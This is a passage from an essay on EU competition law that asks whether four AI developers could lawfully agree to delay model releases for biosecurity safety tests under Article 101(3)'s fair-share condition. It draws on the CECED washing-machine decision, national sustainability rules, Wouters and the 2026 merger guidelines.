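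A defender can answer that those cases concerned credit registers and card fees, so no judge had to decide whether a two-month wait is fair to customers if it makes a deadly pandemic less likely. That is true, but the Court stated its requirement in general terms, and a national court would need a good reason to depart from it.

The UK Supreme Court's objection that the second condition would then add nothing to the first is harder to answer. The citizen-wide reading must give the fairness condition a separate role. An authority might ask whether the agreement burdens users more than is reasonable, given what they can afford and how far they contribute to the danger. It could then accept a €20 loss for a home subscriber but object if cancer patients had to wait for a better diagnostic tool. This seems workable, but courts would need years to settle how much loss is too much, and companies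 that assess their own agreements would bear the risk in the meantime.

### The Treaties' wider aims

Several general clauses apply to everything the EU does. Article 11 TFEU requires environmental protection to form part of all EU policies. Article 9 requires the EU to take account of human health, and Article 168 goes further by requiring a high level of health protection in all policies. Article 3 of the Treaty on European Union commits the EU to promoting "solidarity between generations". Article 7 TFEU requires consistency between policies, so the Commission cannot treat competition policy in isolation from other policies.

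The health clauses are the most useful for AI safety, because tests that make an engineered pandemic less likely protect human health. The environmental clause, which is the focus of most debate about sustainability agreements, does little to support such tests. Solidarity between generations is the closest the Treaties come to protecting people not yet born, but it is one of many aims, and nobody has worked out what it would require of a competition authority.

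These clauses can help a court choose between two readings that the wording allows, but they can hardly make someone a consumer of a product she does not use. Article 12 also requires the EU to take account of consumer protection, and an opponent can cite it to argue against counting benefits to all citizens.

The Commission believes it has no authority to adopt a wider reading of fair share. Its guidelines explain what the Treaty and the Court's judgments require, and it is right that it cannot relax a Treaty condition by rewriting a guideline. But the Court has never held, in a case about public safety, that benefits to other citizens are irrelevant to fair share, so the Commission has more room than it thinks. It could, for instance, adopt the wider reading in a decision and let the Court review it.

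### Whether users deserve compensation for waiting

One argument is that consumers whose purchases endanger others need not be compensated when higher prices result from removing the danger. EU environmental policy is based on the principle that the polluter should pay. If a factory stops dumping waste in a river because the law forbids it, the people downstream don't owe its customers compensation for higher prices.

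Full compensation starts from the opposite baseline, that users are entitled to the faster release and must be compensated for giving it up. In the group of a hundred, skipping the tests saves the thirty users €600 of delay but exposes them to €300 of extra risk, so they gain €300. It also exposes the other seventy people to €700 of risk without compensation. If the users had to buy the seventy's consent, they could offer at most €300 against that €700 of risk, so they would have to accept the wait. Waiting is therefore a loss to the users only if they were entitled to impose the risk in the first place.

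The pollution a driver causes rises roughly in line with the petrol she buys. By contrast, a home subscriber who asks a chatbot for recipes adds almost nothing to the danger of an AI-enabled pandemic, which comes mainly from the developers who build and release the model and the few people who would misuse it. Her subscription does help to finance the race between developers, but that links her to the danger much more weakly than burning petrol links a driver to pollution.

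The principle also applies first to the companies, because four developers that profit from a dangerous product resemble the polluting factory more than their customers do. On this argument, the developers should bear the cost of the delay themselves, perhaps by cutting prices during the two months. A defender can reply that a price cut large enough to cover that cost might make the agreement unprofitable, so nobody would sign it and the seventy would stay in danger. This is a practical reason to let users bear some of the cost, but it doesn't show that they deserve to.

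### Companies as policymakers

If everyone's benefit counts, the developers are the first to decide how much inconvenience users should accept for the sake of strangers. Normally a parliament that users help elect makes such choices after a debate. The developers also have a stake in the decision, since a joint delay spares each of them the cost of rushing.

Critics raised the same worry about the EU's new rules on mergers. Annika Stöhr and Oliver Budzinski warned in ProMarket's *2026 EU Draft Merger Guidelines* that adding industrial and security goals could let businesses capture regulation. BEUC (2026) did not want the rules used to pursue political objectives "at consumers' expense". The danger is at least as great for agreements, because companies can sign them without notifying anyone.

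Limiting the wider reading to goals that a legislature has already set would answer much of this objection, because elected bodies would choose the goals and the companies would decide only how to pursue them. The Commission already accepts something similar for treaties. As Simmons & Simmons explain, an agreement solely to comply with a legally binding international treaty is unlikely to fall under the prohibition. If the September 2026 call by 21 countries' leaders for mandatory testing led to a treaty with sufficiently precise tests, the four developers could probably agree to comply with it without having to satisfy the fair-share condition.

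### Whether the public would get much for its money

Maarten Pieter Schinkel, an economist at the University of Amsterdam, and several co-authors doubt that a more lenient rule would deliver the benefits companies promise. In a 2017 model by Schinkel and Yossi Spiegel, companies first choose how much to invest in sustainability and then compete on price or output. Consumers value sustainable products, so a company that invests more takes customers from its rivals. If the companies may agree on how much to invest, none of them can gain customers by investing more than the others, and they all invest less. An agreement on prices or output, which is the kind competition law is most meant to prevent, can have the opposite effect, because each customer becomes more profitable and so more worth attracting.

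The model assumes that customers will pay for the benefit. It is therefore a serious objection to an agreement on reliability or privacy, where AI developers compete and a common standard could weaken their efforts. It is a much weaker objection to an agreement on tests that mainly protect third parties, because there is little competition over such tests for an agreement to weaken.

Schinkel and his co-authors also argue that profit-seeking companies will supply only as much public benefit as they need to win the exemption. In the market of 100 million users, counting all EU citizens would lower the required cut in risk by a factor of 4.5, so the developers could justify the same two-month delay with tests less than a quarter as effective. The condition that restrictions be indispensable limits this, because an authority can ask why weak tests need two months, but it does not oblige the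 companies to do the most good they can.

They add that a voluntary agreement can reduce the pressure on governments to legislate. For AI this could be a drawback, since a mandatory rule would also bind developers that stayed out of the agreement.

### The washing-machine decision

The European Commission once adopted something close to the citizen-wide reading in a decision on washing machines. In 1997 CECED, the European association of household appliance makers, and its members agreed to stop making and importing inefficient models. The Spanish version of the decision, *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000), cites a regulation from June 1999, so the date in its title must be a misprint. The EU's Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2004) dates the decision to 24 January 2000.

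The EU's energy label graded machines from A to G. The manufacturers, who came to hold more than 95% of the market, agreed to give up classes E to G after 1997 and class D after 1999, with a few exceptions. Classes D to G made up 10% to 11% of sales in 1997, but they included 1,718 of the 2,730 models available in 1995. Upgrading a machine added €6.30 to €60 to its production cost, or 1.2% to 11.5% of the average retail price. The Commission found that the agreement restricted competition by object, but exempted it until the end of 2001.

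It first identified individual benefits. Lower electricity bills would repay buyers within nine to 40 months. It then gave the following estimates for pollution. The last column shows their product.

| Pollutant | Reduction by 2010 | External cost per tonne | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 3.5 million tonnes | €41 to €61 | €144 million to €214 million |
| Sulphur dioxide | 17,000 tonnes | €4,000 to €7,000 | €68 million to €119 million |
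| Nitrous oxide | 6,000 tonnes | €3,000 to €5,000 | €18 million to €30 million |
| Total | | | €230 million to €363 million |

The European Commission concluded, on what it called reasonable assumptions, that the benefits to society would be more than seven times the extra purchase cost. It added that these benefits would give users a fair share even if individual buyers gained nothing.

Taken literally, that sentence would support most of the four developers' case. In the example with a €100 million loss, the total benefit is €520 million, or 5.2 times the loss, and the decision does not require benefits to be at least seven times the loss. The decision also shows that a restriction by object can qualify for exemption under Article 101(3).

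But the Commission didn't need the sentence, because buyers were saving money on their bills. Buyers also made up most of the population, since washing-machine ownership ranged from 77% of households in Sweden to 96% in Spain. Carbon dioxide does its damage worldwide, so European buyers would receive only a small part of the benefit from cutting it. Sulphur dioxide does most of its damage closer to the power station, and accounts for about 30% of the total value. If the sevenfold benefit had the same composition, the cut in sulphur alone was worth about twice the extra cost of the machines. Even if washing-machine owners received only 77% of that, they would gain more than the extra cost. The agreement would therefore have passed a full-compensation test too, and only the Commission's reasoning supports the citizen-wide reading.

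The washing-machine decision is also a weaker precedent because of the Commission's practice at the time. Bellis (2023), in *The Undue Reliance on Article 101(3) TFEU*, recalls that the Commission checked the four conditions loosely before 2004, without elaborate economic analysis. According to European Sources Online, the Commission later closed its examination of similar CECED agreements on dishwashers and water heaters because the energy savings and environmental benefits outweighed the restrictions. Bellis notes that no individual Commission decision has rested on Article 101(3) since 2004. The Commission has therefore never overruled the washing-machine decision in a later case, but it has had no case in which to do so, and its 2004 and 2023 guidance takes the narrower view.

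### Dutch, Austrian and British rules

Three national systems have gone further than the Commission, all of them for the environment.

ACM, the Dutch competition authority, published a second draft of its guidelines on sustainability agreements in January 2021. The draft singled out environmental-damage agreements, which reduce harm such as greenhouse gas emissions or pollution of air, water and soil. If such an agreement efficiently helped to meet a national or international standard or a concrete policy goal, benefits to the rest of society could count and users did not have to be fully compensated. ACM reasoned that users' demand helps to create the damage and that users share in the improvement like everyone else. For other aims, such as animal welfare or working conditions, ACM still required full compensation for users.

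ACM never finalised the draft. In October 2023 it issued a policy rule that follows the Commission's Guidelines but keeps part of the earlier idea in how ACM sets its enforcement priorities. ACM will not investigate an environmental-damage agreement further if, at first sight, the agreement is necessary, its benefits outweigh the harm, and customers receive an appreciable and objective part of those benefits. Under Regulation 1/2003, a national authority can decide that it has no grounds to act, but it cannot declare that an agreement complies with Article 101. ACM's promise therefore covers only its own conduct, and the Commission could still investigate and customers could still sue.

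Since September 2021, section 2 of the Austrian Cartel Act has treated consumers as receiving a fair share if the benefit contributes substantially to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy. This is the clearest rule in this group, because an Austrian court need not ask whether customers benefit individually. But the statute governs only Austrian law. Article 101 also applies to any agreement that may affect trade between member states, which will always include agreements between companies that sell the same AI model in 27 countries. If EU law prohibits such an agreement, a national exemption can't make it lawful.

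In October 2023, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) issued its Green Agreements Guidance on the British equivalent of Article 101. For agreements to combat climate change, benefits to all UK consumers can count, as long as they are in line with binding requirements or well-established national or international targets. The CMA justified this special treatment by the scale of the threat and the UK's commitments to deal with it. For other environmental aims, such as biodiversity, the CMA considers benefits to consumers in the relevant market. The guidance does not cover purely social aims.

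| Rule | Benefits to other citizens count for | Could the four developers use it for their tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch draft guidelines, 2021 | Environmental damage | No, and ACM has replaced the draft |
| Dutch policy rule, 2023 | Environmental damage, as an enforcement priority | No |
| Austrian Cartel Act, 2021 | Ecological sustainability and climate neutrality | No, and it cannot override Article 101 |
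| UK guidance, 2023 | Climate change | No, and it has no effect in the EU |

If the same developers agreed to run their data centres on low-carbon electricity, they would have a serious argument under each current rule, within its territory. The rules support the tests only by analogy. The CMA's reasons fit AI surprisingly well, since a global catastrophe is at least as large a threat as climate change and no customer can buy protection from it individually. But AI has no equivalent of the emissions targets that governments have committed to, which an authority can use to check an agreement. The AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks without setting an acceptable probability of disaster or a date for reaching it.

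The EU's farm rules, which covered the organic wine agreement, have no fair-share test, and Bellis sees no reason to reserve such a pragmatic approach for agriculture. But agriculture is legally different, because Article 42 TFEU lets the EU legislature decide how far the competition rules apply to farm products, and no such provision exists for AI. The nearest general power is in Article 103, which lets the Council define the scope of Article 101 in particular branches of the economy. It is doubtful that the Council could use that power to remove a condition written into the Treaty.

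### The *Wouters* exception

Another way to count benefits to citizens is to avoid Article 101(3) altogether. In *Wouters*, the Dutch bar had forbidden lawyers to form partnerships with accountants, to protect lawyers' independence and duty of secrecy. The Court of Justice asked whether the rule served a legitimate aim, whether its restrictive effects were inherent in pursuing that aim, and whether it went further than necessary. The rule passed on all three points, so it fell outside the prohibition, and nobody had to show that clients who wanted a combined firm received anything in return.

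Bellis considers this the more promising route for collective benefits. He thinks Article 101(3) is poorly suited to agreements with non-economic aims because it focuses on efficiencies for consumers.

The exception depends less strictly on public-law powers than *Wouters* alone might suggest. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), two long-distance swimmers challenged their doping bans, and the Court applied the same reasoning to anti-doping rules that private bodies had written for international sport. It accepted that fair competition and athletes' health were legitimate aims, and examined whether the threshold for a positive test and the penalties were excessive.

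A safety aim does not guarantee that a defence will succeed. In *API* (2014), the Italian authorities defended minimum charges for road haulage by arguing that underpaid hauliers cut corners on safety. The Court rejected the defence because the authorities had shown no real link between the charges and safety, and because vehicle inspections and limits on driving hours already protected road users with less harm to competition. The four developers would likewise face the question of whether the AI Act already protects the public with less harm to competition.

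On 21 December 2023, in three sports cases, the Court limited the *Wouters* exception to conduct that restricts competition only by effect. Restrictions by object can therefore be justified only under Article 101(3). The cases were *European Superleague*; *International Skating Union*, on bans for speed skaters who joined unauthorised events; and *Royal Antwerp*, on quotas for locally trained players. A month later, in *Em akaunt BG*, the Court refused to apply the exception to minimum fees set by the Bulgarian bar, the same kind of body as in *Wouters*. Bellis's article, published in December 2023, does not discuss the sports judgments.

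Article 101(1) lists limits on "technical development" as an example of what it prohibits, which makes it more likely that the four developers' delay is a restriction by object. The developers could reduce that risk if an association open to every developer published a safety standard with objective criteria, and each member could release a model as soon as it passed. Any delay would then result from testing rather than from an agreed date, which looks more like an anti-doping rule than a pact to launch late. However, in the washing-machine decision, the Commission found a restriction by object in what was essentially a minimum standard. The Court has since insisted that such a finding requires a sufficient degree of harm to competition, so the Commission might not reach the same conclusion today.

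### The 2026 Merger Guidelines

The Commission could have widened its approach in its draft merger guidelines of 30 April 2026, which an Italian banking-law site reproduced as *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE sulle concentrazioni fra imprese* (2026). The draft mentions collective benefits to a wider section of society, but it copies the 2023 overlap test for agreements almost word for word, including the requirement of full compensation.

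The draft is stricter in one respect. It counts collective benefits only if they "fully compensate substantially all harmed consumers", although the European Commission accepts elsewhere in the draft that consumers need compensation only as a group. The stricter test could matter if it were also applied to agreements. It would probably be met if one million of 100 million users lost heavily, because the other 99% would count as substantially all, but probably not if five of thirty users were software businesses that ended up worse off.

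A footnote extends the Commission's doubts about widely dispersed benefits to benefits that reach only consumers in distant markets. The draft refers to society "in the EU or the internal market", which suggests that the Commission would not even count a farmer in Kenya as a beneficiary.

Wolters Kluwer's *Efficiencies in the Draft EU Merger Guidelines* criticises the draft for excluding too many benefits. It argues that a recital of the Merger Regulation directs the Commission to efficiencies that counteract the effects on competition and "in particular" the harm to consumers, so other benefits can also count. It prefers the CMA's proposed guidance on merger efficiencies, under which benefits in any UK market could qualify. It also points out that a cut in carbon emissions can be attributed to the harmed consumers in several ways, such as an equal share per person or a share based on exposure,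 and that these can give different results.

This is a good argument about mergers, but it does little to help the four developers. Much of it relies on the fact that the Merger Regulation does not contain the sentence about consumers' fair share that the Commission borrowed from Article 101. If the critics succeeded, merger control would loosen, but agreements would still have to meet the Treaty's condition.

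The Commission adopted the final merger guidelines on 7 December 2026, and they apply to mergers notified after 1 January 2027. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) lists sustainability, resilience and benefits that take longer to appear among the key elements, but no wider test for benefits outside the market. The final wording may still differ from the draft. Before the adoption, Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reported that the EU's top competition official planned to explain how environmental resilience could help a merger win approval.

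Merger practice is also unlikely to clarify the overlap test soon. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026), the Commission approved more than 99% of the mergers it reviewed in the past ten years, 95% of them without conditions, so few cases will depend on a benefit to society. The draft merger guidelines have no direct legal effect on agreements, but they are useful evidence of the Commission's thinking. The Commission chose the same rule three years after the Horizontal Guidelines, although it was free to propose a broader one.
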